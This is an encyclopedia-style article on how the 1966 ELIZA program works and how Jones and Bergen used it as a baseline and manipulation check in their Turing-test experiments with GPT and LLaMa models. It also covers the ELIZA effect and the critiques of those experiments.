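# ELIZA as a baseline in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, and the ELIZA effect

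## ELIZA and the Turing test

ELIZA is a computer program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. It produces typed conversation by matching patterns in the user's words and filling in templates. Some sixty years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, entered it in a series of Turing tests, experiments in which people try to tell a machine from a human by text alone. It did about as well as some of the language models tested. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that participants chose ELIZA over a real person as the human in 23 percent of games, and chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model given minimal instructions, in 21 percent.

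### How ELIZA produces a reply

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a system with two parts. The program is a general tool for taking sentences apart and reassembling the pieces. A separate file, the script, contains everything specific to one kind of conversation, listing keywords and the rules that go with each. Changing the script changes the conversation, and by 1966 there were scripts in English, Welsh and German. The largest keyword dictionary anyone had tried held about fifty words.

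When the user types a sentence, the program scans it from left to right and looks up each word in the dictionary. As it goes, it also replaces some words regardless of context, mostly pronouns, so "I" and "me" become "you", "my" becomes "your", and "you" becomes "I". Once it has found a keyword, it throws away everything after the next comma or period, so it works on only a single phrase or sentence.

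Keywords have ranks, and the highest-ranking one in the sentence normally determines the reply. Weizenbaum illustrates this with "I know everybody laughed at me". If "I" determined the reply, the program would print something like "You say you know everybody laughed at you", which is dull. The script ranks "everybody" above "I", on the theory that people who use words like "everybody" usually have somebody specific in mind, so the program replies "Who in particular are you thinking of".

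The program then has to take the sentence apart. Weizenbaum's worked example is "It seems that you hate me". The reader is to imagine a foreigner with little English who understands only "you" and "me" but wants to appear interested. A decomposition rule does the foreigner's job. It has the form (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, and it splits the sentence into four parts:

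1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

That template has the reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 means "put the third part here". The program drops "It seems that", copies "hate" into the slot, and prints "What makes you think I hate you". It does not use the meaning of "hate", and would copy "hate and love" into the slot in the same way.

The working script differs from this example in one detail. The program swaps pronouns during the scan, so the sentence has already become "It seems that I hate you" when the program applies the templates. It tries a keyword's templates in order and stops at the first that fits, which here is (0 I 0 YOU). In the script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix, this template has seven replies, and the program uses all seven before it repeats one. A user who typed the sentence into a freshly loaded ELIZA would get the first reply, "Why do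 you think I hate you", while the reply in the worked example is third.

Often the input contains no keyword, and the program prints a remark that fits almost anything, such as "Please go on" or "What does that suggest to you". As a more impressive fallback, it stores a rewritten copy of any sentence in which "my" is the top keyword, and it may print that copy later when another input matches nothing. The sample conversation in the 1966 paper ends with an example. The user types early on that her boyfriend made her come here. Many lines later she types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here.

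This last line seems to show both memory and insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that it is the only line in the conversation that draws on anything except the sentence just before it, so the reader supplies any other continuity.

### The DOCTOR script

The script behind that conversation is DOCTOR, which imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, a follower of the psychologist Carl Rogers who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. The role suits ELIZA, which has almost no information about the world and so needs a conversation in which ignorance does not look suspicious. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that it is the speaker who makes this assumption, and that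 it may be false even with a real psychiatrist. The speaker then credits the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability that the programmer did not have to build.

The therapist role also lets the program answer every question with another question. Its script includes "Why do you ask" and "What answer would please you most". People generally expect such replies from a therapist, though they would soon find them maddening from a friend or a shop assistant.

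Weizenbaum may not have cared much about therapy itself. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that he built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret and misinterpret a machine's words, and never meant it as a chatbot. Shrager relies partly on the title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. The paper's discussion section supports this reading, because it proposes experiments in which subjects believe that a human at a similar typewriter in another room is writing the replies. Researchers could then make the program systematically worse and see when subjects stopped believing this. Weizenbaum had therefore already thought of using ELIZA roughly as Jones and Bergen later did.

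The script depends on the user's cooperation, though. Before talking to DOCTOR, people were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to leave that role. Weizenbaum found it remarkable how quickly the replies deteriorated when somebody left it.

Participants in the San Diego experiments were never in the role to begin with. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran ELIZA as a modern Python program with the DOCTOR script, and so did Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Their participants expected a stranger on the other end, either another volunteer or an AI posing as one. What they got was a therapist. Some rules in Weizenbaum's printed script suggest how that must have felt:

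- "Hello" produces "How do you do. Please state your problem".
- A question about the witness's name produces "I am not interested in names".
- "Computer" and "machine" have the highest rank in the whole script, so the obvious question, "Are you a computer", produces "Do computers worry you".

None of these is a good answer from someone trying to pass as an ordinary person on the internet, though none is a factual mistake.

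### What Weizenbaum reported about ELIZA's users

Weizenbaum's first report is a single sentence in the 1966 paper. He wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and called this "a striking form of Turing's test". He did not say how many subjects there were or what they had heard about the program beforehand. He evidently did not regard this as a proper experiment, since he immediately asked what design would make it more rigorous.

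The famous story about Weizenbaum's secretary came a year later. She had watched him work on the program for a long time, and one day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him whether he would mind leaving the room. Weizenbaum adds that "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". He retold the story in a much darker tone in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Berry and Ciston (2024), in a blog post on the secretary's identity, quote passages from the book in which he describes being startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. He now thought that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

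These accounts are anecdotal. Berry and Ciston, who belong to a team that studies ELIZA's archives, found several versions of the sample conversation and signs that Weizenbaum tidied it before publication. They also note that later writers often merge the secretary with the "young lady" in that conversation, who may have been a different person. For a while the team wondered whether either woman had existed. In August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of the secretary's name, so she at least was probably real.

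The subjects of 1966 were mistaken about who or what was typing, while the secretary was not mistaken but still wanted privacy. Later writers call both of these rather different reactions the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute understanding, feeling or humanity to a simple program.

### Turing's game and its two versions

The test that Weizenbaum had in mind goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with something less vague, a parlour game for three players. An interrogator puts questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, receives typed answers, and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

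Modern versions usually drop the question of sex. A human and a machine both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to find the human. Jones and Bergen call both the human and the machine witnesses, a word Turing also used. Their five-minute limit also goes back to Turing, who predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Some later writers turned this into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools people 30 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen consider that figure arbitrary and use 50 percent.

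Jones and Bergen's 2023 and 2024 studies used a two-party test, in which an interrogator chats with one witness for up to five minutes and then decides whether it was a human or an AI. A witness's pass rate, which the 2023 study calls its success rate, is the share of games in which interrogators judge it human. The two-party test is easier to run because a game against a machine needs only one human online. It also removes chance differences in which human the machine competes against.

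The 2025 study used the three-party format, which is closer to Turing's original test. The interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time on a split screen and then has to pick the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it. Jones and Bergen expected this format to be harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person instead of relying on a mental picture of how people talk.

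In both versions chance is 50 percent, the rate that random guessing would give, but this baseline is more reliable in the three-party test. In the two-party test, an interrogator who learns nothing from the conversation might still answer "AI" 70 percent of the time out of general suspicion. Every witness, human or machine, would then have a pass rate of 30 percent, and it would look as if the interrogator had detected something. Jones and Bergen observed a general bias toward "AI" verdicts in their first study. Suspicion cannot lower the machine's score in this way in the three-party test, because exactly one of the two witnesses is human and the interrogator has to choose between them. A blind choice picks the machine as the human half the time. A machine's win rate and that of its human opponents also always add up to 100 percent, whereas the pass rates of humans and machines in a two-party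 test can both be high or both be low.

A score near 50 percent could therefore come from a machine that imitates people well, or from interrogators who are credulous or not paying attention. To help distinguish these, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program. They wanted to measure the ELIZA effect, or how often people judge even a very simple program to be human. They also wanted a manipulation check, a comparison with an obvious expected result, to confirm that their experiment could detect a difference between a human and a machine.

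## How often ELIZA was judged human, compared with newer models

Interrogators judged ELIZA human in 17 to 27 percent of games across the groups that Jones and Bergen tested, while the language models in the table below scored from 5 to 77 percent. Whether a model beat ELIZA depended largely on its instructions. Some of the comparisons that made ELIZA famous again are based on very few games.

The table gives the main results as pass rates for the two-party tests and win rates for the three-party tests. In the three-party tests, the human score is 100% minus the machine's score. A persona prompt tells a model to write as a particular kind of person, usually a casual young internet user. LLaMa is Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and the other language models are OpenAI's.

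| Test | ELIZA (games) | Language models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party, public website, October 2023 version | 27% (60) | GPT-3.5: 5–14%; GPT-4: 6–41%, depending on prompt | 63% |
| Same test, final version, 2024 | 22% (171) | GPT-3.5: 5–20%; GPT-4: 6–50%, depending on prompt | 66% |
| Two-party, paid participants, 2024 | 22% (about 100) | With persona: GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% | 67% |
| Two-party, students, 2025 | about 25% | GPT-4o: about 25% with a minimal prompt, 77% with persona | 71% |
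| Three-party, students, 2025 | 18% (60) | Without persona: GPT-4o 17%, LLaMa 26%, GPT-4.5 28%. With persona: LLaMa 45%, GPT-4.5 69% | – |
| Three-party, paid participants, 2025 | 27% (73) | Without persona: GPT-4o 25%, GPT-4.5 42%, LLaMa 47%. With persona: LLaMa 65%, GPT-4.5 76% | – |
| Three-party, 15-minute games, 2026 | 17% (95) | With persona: LLaMa 56%, GPT-5 59% | – |

### The public test and the headlines

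Jones and Bergen ran their first test on a public website and recruited unpaid players through social media. People could play as often as they liked, though about half played only once. The October 2023 version of the paper covers 1,405 games, and the final version covers 4,730.

Each language-model witness combined a model, a prompt and a temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The first version had 25 such witnesses and the final one had 45. Most used GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, served as a baseline alongside ELIZA.

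The October version reported that ELIZA was judged human 27 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the better of two GPT-3.5 prompts. The press covered the result in early December. Slashdot's *1960s Chatbot ELIZA Beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 In a Recent Turing Test Study* relayed a report from the technology site Ars Technica. PC Gamer's *A Chatbot from the 1960s has thoroughly beaten OpenAI's GPT-3.5* called ELIZA nearly twice as successful. In *Just now, from Sam Altman himself*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found it embarrassing that software that could run on his watch was competitive with a model trained on huge clusters of chips. He also questioned whether the result mattered, because he would rather replace the Turing test with a test of comprehension.

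The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT beaten by 1960s computer program in Turing test study*, overstated the results. Jones and Bergen tested the underlying models with their own prompts, not the ChatGPT product. GPT-4, which was available to paying ChatGPT users at the time, was judged human 41 percent of the time with its best prompt.

Even the narrower claim about GPT-3.5 rested on only 21 games, of which it was judged human in three (14 percent). Three more "human" verdicts would have raised its rate to 29 percent, ahead of ELIZA.

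### Why GPT-3.5 played so few games

The samples were this small because Jones and Bergen were searching for good prompts, so their software did not share the games out equally. Before each game against a machine, it drew a random number between 0 and 1 for every witness, and the witness with the highest number played. The numbers came from beta distributions, one for each witness:

- The two parameters of a witness's distribution were its past wins and its past losses, with each game weighted by how confident the interrogator had been.
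- A witness with few games has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high number and gets another try.
- A witness with many losses has a distribution bunched near zero, so it rarely plays again.

Giving more games to the prompts that score well is an efficient way to find the best one, but it measures the weak ones poorly. A prompt with unlucky early results is rarely used again, so its score stays low, while one with lucky early results stays in use and its score tends to fall. A GPT-4 prompt code-named November scored 40 percent over 140 games in the paper's first version and 31 percent over 446 games in the final one. The two GPT-3.5 prompts from the first version had still been used in only 21 games each by the final version. Jones and Bergen warn that the lowest scores are based on the fewest games and may be less reliable.

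In the later version, ELIZA had played 171 games and its pass rate had dropped to 22 percent. The totals in the two versions imply that it passed only about 20 percent of the games added after October. ELIZA still outscored every GPT-3.5 witness, but its lead had almost disappeared, since the best GPT-3.5 prompt had now passed 20 percent of its 79 games.

Pooling the GPT-3.5 prompts gives ELIZA a somewhat larger lead. The four prompts listed in the final version received about 24 "human" verdicts in 149 games, or 16 percent. If ELIZA and GPT-3.5 were equally convincing, a gap at least this large would occur by chance roughly one time in five. This is a rough calculation from the published percentages, not one that Jones and Bergen made, and it treats all games as independent. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-3.5 with these prompts, which is surprising for a program from 1966, but the results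 don't show that it did better.

Some GPT-4 witnesses did no better than ELIZA. One used a prompt that Daniel Jannai and colleagues had published after their own large online test, in which people mistook bots for humans about 40 percent of the time. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the witness using that prompt was judged human in 21 percent of 43 games. Pass rates from different experiments are hard to compare, which is one reason to include ELIZA in the same experiment as the models.

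### GPT-3.5 gets a second try

Jones and Bergen fixed the sampling problem in their next test. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played one game. Participants were randomly assigned to be either a human witness or an interrogator for one of four witness types: ELIZA, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or a human. Each type therefore played about 100 games, however badly it did. Jones and Bergen also preregistered the study, putting their hypotheses and planned analysis on public record beforehand.

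Both language models used a lightly edited version of Dragon, the most successful prompt from the public test. Dragon describes a young, slightly sassy person who types fast, spells badly, swears occasionally and doesn't know much. GPT-3.5 was judged human 50 percent of the time and GPT-4 54 percent, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA. With samples of this size, the 28-point gap between GPT-3.5 and ELIZA is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

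So ELIZA does not beat GPT-3.5 in general. The better prompt, Dragon, probably does not explain GPT-3.5's rise to a 50 percent pass rate, because GPT-3.5 had already played 28 games with Dragon in the public test and passed in only 14 percent of them. Bad luck in those 28 games is also unlikely to explain so large a difference.

The other scores barely changed between the two tests, so more gullible interrogators don't explain GPT-3.5's higher score either. GPT-4 with Dragon went from 50 to 54 percent, humans went from 66 to 67, and ELIZA stayed the same. The remaining possible causes are a change in the model and the small edits to its prompt. The Prolific test used a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in January 2024, probably newer than the one in most of the public games. The new version seems the likelier cause, but Jones and Bergen did not test this.

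The 2025 conference version of the paper added a replication with students, where the effect of the prompt is much clearer. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o with the persona prompt was judged human 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than real humans, at 71 percent. Seminar slides summarizing the replication put ELIZA at about 25 percent, level with GPT-4o on a minimal prompt. A prompt for a sardonic persona brought GPT-4o to 50 percent.

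### GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the three-party test

The three-party experiment had 126 students and 158 Prolific workers. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator, and in those four met one machine from each of four groups. The control group was ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona, so each interrogator met only one of the two. The other three groups were GPT-4.5 with a persona, LLaMa with a persona, and both of these models without a persona.

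ELIZA won 31 of its 133 games and GPT-4o won 27 of 125. Two more wins would have brought GPT-4o level, so the two were effectively tied. ELIZA was about two percentage points ahead in both populations.

It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 without a persona was more convincing than ELIZA. It was judged human more often, by 9 percentage points among the students and 15 on Prolific. Jones and Bergen tested the two populations separately and got p-values of 0.218 and 0.061. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two witnesses were equally convincing, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The journal version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), calls it striking that, without a persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA. But with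 60 to 76 games per witness in each population, a test can easily miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points.

Across both populations, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 50 of 141 games, or 35 percent, against 23 percent for ELIZA. A simple comparison of these proportions gives a z-score of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. Jones and Bergen did not make this calculation, and it is rough because it ignores that the same people judged several games. It suggests that small samples partly explain the null result, and that GPT-4.5 was probably somewhat more convincing than ELIZA. LLaMa without a persona won 38 percent of its games overall, and its win rate was statistically significantly higher than ELIZA's on Prolific but not among the students.

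The journal version also adds an experiment with longer games. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes with no option to stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and LLaMa won 56 percent. ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17 percent), its lowest score in any of the tests, excluding interrogators' first games on the public website.

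Extra time may have hurt ELIZA, which had won 27 percent of the five-minute games on Prolific, but a drop of this size could also be due to chance. Interrogators who faced ELIZA in the five-minute test were less accurate in longer games, which seems to suggest that extra time helped it, but they could end a game whenever they liked, and those who recognized ELIZA as a machine immediately had little reason to keep typing. Every language model in the 15-minute test had a persona, so that test adds no evidence about how ELIZA compares with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 without a persona.

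### What the persona prompt changes

The prompt without a persona still told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the rules, a description of the interface and recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act like someone young, fairly introverted, familiar with internet culture and inclined to use slang.

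With these additions, GPT-4.5 went from 36 to 73 percent, and LLaMa from 38 to 56. Each model had the same knowledge and ability to reason in both conditions. Adding a description of a teenager increased GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA from 13 points to 50, which suggests that the lead mostly reflects how far the model has moved away from the manner of an AI assistant, rather than its intelligence. That manner tends to be polite, wordy and eager to help.

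The public test contains some smaller examples of this sensitivity. With the Dragon prompt, GPT-4 scored 50 percent when instructed to make some spelling and grammar errors, and 35 percent when instructed to make only a few. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduced Dragon's score from 50 to 30 percent, although temperature had no consistent effect across prompts. The uneven sampling also affects these numbers, but differences of 15 or 20 points are larger than ELIZA's original lead over GPT-3.5.

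Model quality matters to some extent. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with every prompt they shared in the public test, and GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o when neither had a persona. But GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 in the Prolific test. Jones and Bergen had predicted a difference there but found no significant one.

Jones and Bergen partly agree with the objection that a really capable model should not need to be told how a human types. They think it significant that strong models could not easily infer what would make them seem human, even though they knew what the game was. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen likewise distinguishes being able to appear humanlike from being able to work out what that takes. So the low scores without a persona reveal a limitation, though possibly only with this particular prompt, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge.

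Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's persona by hand, and Jones and Bergen point out that its behavior comes from human instructions just as much as a prompted model's does. ELIZA's tie with GPT-4o is therefore between a program with a persona and a model without one. The comparison with persona-prompted models is uneven in the opposite direction, because Jones and Bergen tried five prompts and seven language models before choosing the witnesses for the three-party test. ELIZA always ran on the DOCTOR script, and nobody looked for the script that would make it most convincing as a stranger on the internet.

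When the first results came out in 2023, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued on X that a test of behavior does not reveal capability, because OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to sound formal and avoid opinions. He expected prompts to have only a limited effect on this and thought training on human chat logs would work better. He was right about the assistant manner, but prompts were enough that judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people as the human in nearly three out of four games.

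## ELIZA as a check on the experiment

A machine passes Jones and Bergen's two-party test if its score does not differ significantly from 50 percent. Guessing, inattention and too few games can also produce that result. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not all guessing, but the experiment might still have missed a machine only slightly worse than a person.

### The problem with finding no difference

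Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, raised this objection to the Turing test in general. They wrote that psychology students learn never to design an experiment to detect nothing, because a critic can always ask whether the experimenter looked hard enough or in the right way. Turing's game has this design. If a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge wasn't clever enough to ask telling questions, and the rules don't specify who the judge should be.

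Judges also change over time. When ELIZA first appeared, some people found its conversation quite human. By the 1990s, judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, recognized many programs as machines at the first hint that they resembled ELIZA. Some judges also rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

*Human or Not?* (Jannai et al., 2023) describes a much larger test, an online game that attracted over 1.5 million players in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They correctly identified 73 percent of the humans and 60 percent of the bots, so the bots passed about 40 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen objected that the game had no baseline, so players might simply have been careless. They also thought two minutes was too short, and pointed out that players had to show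 that they were human while questioning their partner.

The point about carelessness is only partly fair. The pass rates for humans and bots were 33 points apart, and they would have been the same if everyone had been guessing. But the game lacked a machine that ought to fail, which would have shown how often these players would accept a bad imitation.

### How the check works

The reasoning behind using ELIZA goes roughly like this:

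1. If a language model scores about 50 percent, either interrogators can't tell it from a person or the experiment can't detect the difference.
2. If the experiment can't detect differences, ELIZA will score about 50 percent too.
3. ELIZA scores well below 50 percent.
4. So the experiment can detect differences, and the model's score reflects how well it imitates people.

Step 2 is the weak step because sensitivity is a matter of degree. An experiment might easily expose ELIZA and still miss the flaws of a better imitation.

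Jones and Bergen first suggested the check in the discussion section of their October 2023 paper, but there they proposed comparing ELIZA and the model with human witnesses instead of with 50 percent. The check made no difference to their verdict at the time, because no GPT-4 prompt came close enough to passing. In the final version of that paper, they listed GPT-3.5 alongside ELIZA as a possible manipulation check. A manipulation check needs a system that will reliably fail. ELIZA has never come near 50 percent, but GPT-3.5 scored 50 percent in their next experiment, so it would have been a bad choice.

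For that next experiment, the 2024 test on Prolific, Jones and Bergen turned the suggestion into a preregistered rule. GPT-4 would pass only if ELIZA's pass rate was significantly below 50 percent and GPT-4's was not. Both conditions held:

- **ELIZA** had a z-value of −5.24. This is the distance from chance in standard errors, and researchers conventionally call anything beyond about 2 in either direction significant. The 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true pass rate, ran from 15 to 31 percent.
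- **GPT-4** had a credible interval of 44 to 63 percent, which includes 50. The preprint prints two different z-values for it, 0.14 and 0.799. A score of 54 out of 100 games gives 0.80, so the second is presumably correct, but neither is close to significant.

The 2025 three-party study used ELIZA in the same way. ELIZA's win rate was again clearly below chance, with z-values of −4.48 among the students and −3.71 on Prolific.

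In the 2024 experiment, though, human witnesses passed significantly more often than GPT-4, at 67 percent versus 54 percent (p = 0.017). In an even mix of games against humans and GPT-4, those rates would make interrogators right about 56 or 57 percent of the time, which is poor but better than guessing. The paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, is accurate only if a 50 percent pass rate is the right standard.

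Jones and Bergen had earlier described matching the human pass rate as a more stringent test, and possibly an unfair one, because the machine has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. In the three-party version, the two standards coincide.

### How much the check could miss

If 44 percent of the interrogators in the 2024 test had flipped a coin and the rest had always recognized ELIZA, ELIZA would have scored 22 percent, as it did. Nobody knows how many interrogators were guessing, but this example shows that many could have been, even though the check rules out that all of them were.

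Even that much guessing would not explain GPT-4's result. If 44 percent of interrogators guessed at random, they would contribute 22 of its 54 percentage points. The other 32 would have to come from the 56 percent who were paying attention. Those interrogators would have judged GPT-4 human about 57 percent of the time and real humans human about 80 percent of the time. Guessing pulls every score toward 50 percent, so it would have shrunk this 23-point gap to the 13 points that Jones and Bergen observed.

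The number of games is a separate weakness. In another hypothetical example, a system has a true pass rate of 42 percent, so interrogators have a slight edge against it. With 100 games, an experimenter would find that rate significantly below chance only about a third of the time. Raising that to 80 percent of the time would take about 300 games. A system as weak as ELIZA would almost always be detected in 100 games, so its failure is little evidence that the experiment can detect small differences.

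Results from the earlier public test reduce this worry somewhat. Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4 with the Dragon prompt passed in 49.7 percent of 855 games there, with a margin of error of about three points. Of those games, 709 were the interrogator's first, so the result doesn't depend on a few people who played repeatedly. The public test was less controlled than the one on Prolific, but its result makes it unlikely that GPT-4 has a large deficit that the small Prolific sample missed.

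### What Jones and Bergen say in reply

Jones and Bergen concede that a critic could always demand a more challenging baseline. A small language model with a good persona prompt would be a natural candidate, because its mistakes would be more like those of the larger models.

Jones and Bergen also have some evidence that interrogators weren't just guessing. When interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human, their average confidence was 73 percent. This is fairly weak evidence, since people can be confident for bad reasons, and interrogators who faced human witnesses tended to be less accurate when they were more confident. The ELIZA results are more useful because interrogators who were more confident about ELIZA were also more often right, which would not happen if they were all guessing at random. The same pattern was weaker for the GPT models.

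With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games in the 2025 study, significantly more than half. Guessing pulls scores toward 50 percent, so it can't raise one to 73, and the result doesn't need ELIZA to support it. Jones and Bergen had already suggested in 2023 that beating the baseline would be the more conservative standard. LLaMa's 45 percent among the students is close to chance, so its interpretation still depends on the ELIZA check.

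Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a score above 50 percent is a sign of a badly run experiment, because by the logic of the test a machine should never outperform humans. This seems too strong. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, but a machine can score higher if it fits interrogators' idea of a human better than actual humans do. Interrogators then notice a real difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses, so it was not strictly indistinguishable from them.

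### ELIZA and the 30 percent threshold

ELIZA's scores are also relevant to the 30 percent pass mark that some later writers took from Turing's prediction. The bots in *Human or Not?* easily exceeded it, and so did several GPT-4 prompts in the first version of the public test.

ELIZA also came close to the 30 percent threshold. It passed in 16 of its 60 games in that version, or 27 percent, and needed only two more "human" verdicts to reach 30. On Prolific in 2025, it passed in 20 of 73 games and again fell two short. Its pass rate in the 2024 test was 22 percent, with a credible interval extending to 31 percent. A program from 1966 could therefore pass a 30 percent threshold by chance.

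ELIZA falls well short of a 50 percent threshold, but Jones and Bergen point out that a witness who said nothing might reach it if interrogators guessed at random. They therefore need ELIZA at that threshold to check that interrogators aren't just guessing. At a threshold of 30 percent, ELIZA is more a reason to drop the threshold than a check on the experiment.

### Were the interrogators good enough?

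Rahimov and colleagues take ELIZA's results in the 2025 study as a sign that the test environment was "problematic and unrepresentative", because interrogators correctly identified "the simple ELIZA bot" only 76 percent of the time. They complain that participants took no quiz to check that they understood the task and received no bonus for correct answers. The conversations were also short, with a median of about eight messages.

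ELIZA's 23 percent win rate could reflect some inattention, but inattention would make GPT-4.5's result more impressive. If random guessing explained all of ELIZA's wins, about 47 percent of interrogators would have been guessing, and the rest would have had to choose GPT-4.5 over the real human about 93 percent of the time to produce its overall win rate of 73 percent. That is implausibly high, so guessing probably explains only part of ELIZA's score. A more serious possibility is that interrogators were trying but looked for the wrong things, which is Hayes and Ford's old objection about the judge's skill. ELIZA's low score doesn't rule this out, because spotting ELIZA may take different skills from spotting a well-prompted language model.

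Rahimov and colleagues ran their own experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to see how much the setup matters. In the simple version, people chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI. The enhanced version lasted five minutes and put a human and an AI side by side. It also included a quiz, and a bonus for both human players if the interrogator chose correctly. Accuracy rose from 68 to 93 percent when the model had no persona prompt, and from 44 to 71 percent when it had one.

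These are large improvements, though each figure comes from only 29 to 41 games. The enhanced version changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show that the quiz or the bonus helped. Jones and Bergen's three-party test already had the side-by-side format and the five minutes. The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because anyone who always answered "AI" in the simple version would have been right every time.

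The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also very weak, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model in the San Diego study. Even so, with a persona prompt it beat the human in 9 of 31 enhanced games (29 percent), slightly more often than ELIZA did in San Diego. Interrogators evidently don't always catch a weak machine, even when they are given quizzes and bonuses.

Participants in the 2025 study became worse at detecting the machine over their eight rounds. Rahimov and colleagues also criticize this repeated play, suggesting that someone who has caught one machine may expect the next one to behave the same way. If so, ELIZA could have affected the scores it was supposed to check, because an interrogator who had just talked to it might expect machines to sound stilted and then take GPT-4.5's slang for a human's. Each interrogator talked to either ELIZA or GPT-4o, so one way to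 test this would be to compare GPT-4.5's later scores in the two groups. The 2024 experiment doesn't have this problem because each person played only once.

Other researchers have found much sharper interrogators. Rahimov and colleagues describe two three-party tests from 2025:

- Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten sessions of about seven minutes each over WhatsApp. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of them.
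- Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97 percent of the time.

The first result does not clearly conflict with the San Diego study, where interrogators caught GPT-4o without a persona 79 percent of the time. At that rate, they would catch it in nine or more of ten games about a third of the time. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test: A Critical Analysis*, also disputes Restrepo Echavarría's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the test, arguing that the conclusion relies on rigid criteria and limited data.

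The 97 percent is harder to reconcile with Jones and Bergen's results. Extra time may partly explain it, but GPT-5 with a persona still won 59 percent of the 15-minute games in San Diego. The two teams also used different models and participants. An ELIZA score from Temtsin's interrogators would help separate these explanations. If they had also caught ELIZA 97 percent of the time, they would probably have been better at the task than the people in San Diego. If ELIZA had fooled them in a fifth of games, it would be more likely that GPT-4 Turbo, as Temtsin's team set it up, was unusually easy to spot.

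## Why some interrogators chose ELIZA, and whether this is the ELIZA effect

Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because they found it a bad conversationalist. They expected an AI to be more helpful, so they concluded they were talking to an uncooperative person. Weizenbaum's users reacted in nearly the opposite way, although both reactions are now called the "ELIZA effect".

### The reasons interrogators gave

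After each game, interrogators could type a reason for their verdict. Jones and Bergen read these reasons and the transcripts in 2023 and suggested three explanations for ELIZA's success.

One possible reason some interrogators chose ELIZA is that its replies are cautious. They are mostly questions, so they contain few facts that an interrogator could check. The language models' replies were riskier. They included mistakes in converting between time zones, for example, and interrogators were also suspicious of witnesses who replied well in a foreign language, since few strangers would happen to know it. ELIZA's caution made it seem uncooperative, but left interrogators without an obvious mistake to point to. This can explain why some of them lacked evidence that ELIZA was a machine, but not why they took it for a person.

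Another explanation is that ELIZA lacks the helpful, friendly and wordy manner that people associate with AI assistants. Interrogators often cited this manner as a reason for an "AI" verdict, and cited brevity or uncooperativeness as reasons for a "human" one. But avoiding the manner may not be enough. One of Jones and Bergen's prompts, code-named Juliet, instructed the model to be blunt and not too formal, friendly, verbose or compliant. In the final version of the study, GPT-4 with this prompt passed in 24 percent of 68 games, about as often as ELIZA, but it may have followed the prompt badly.

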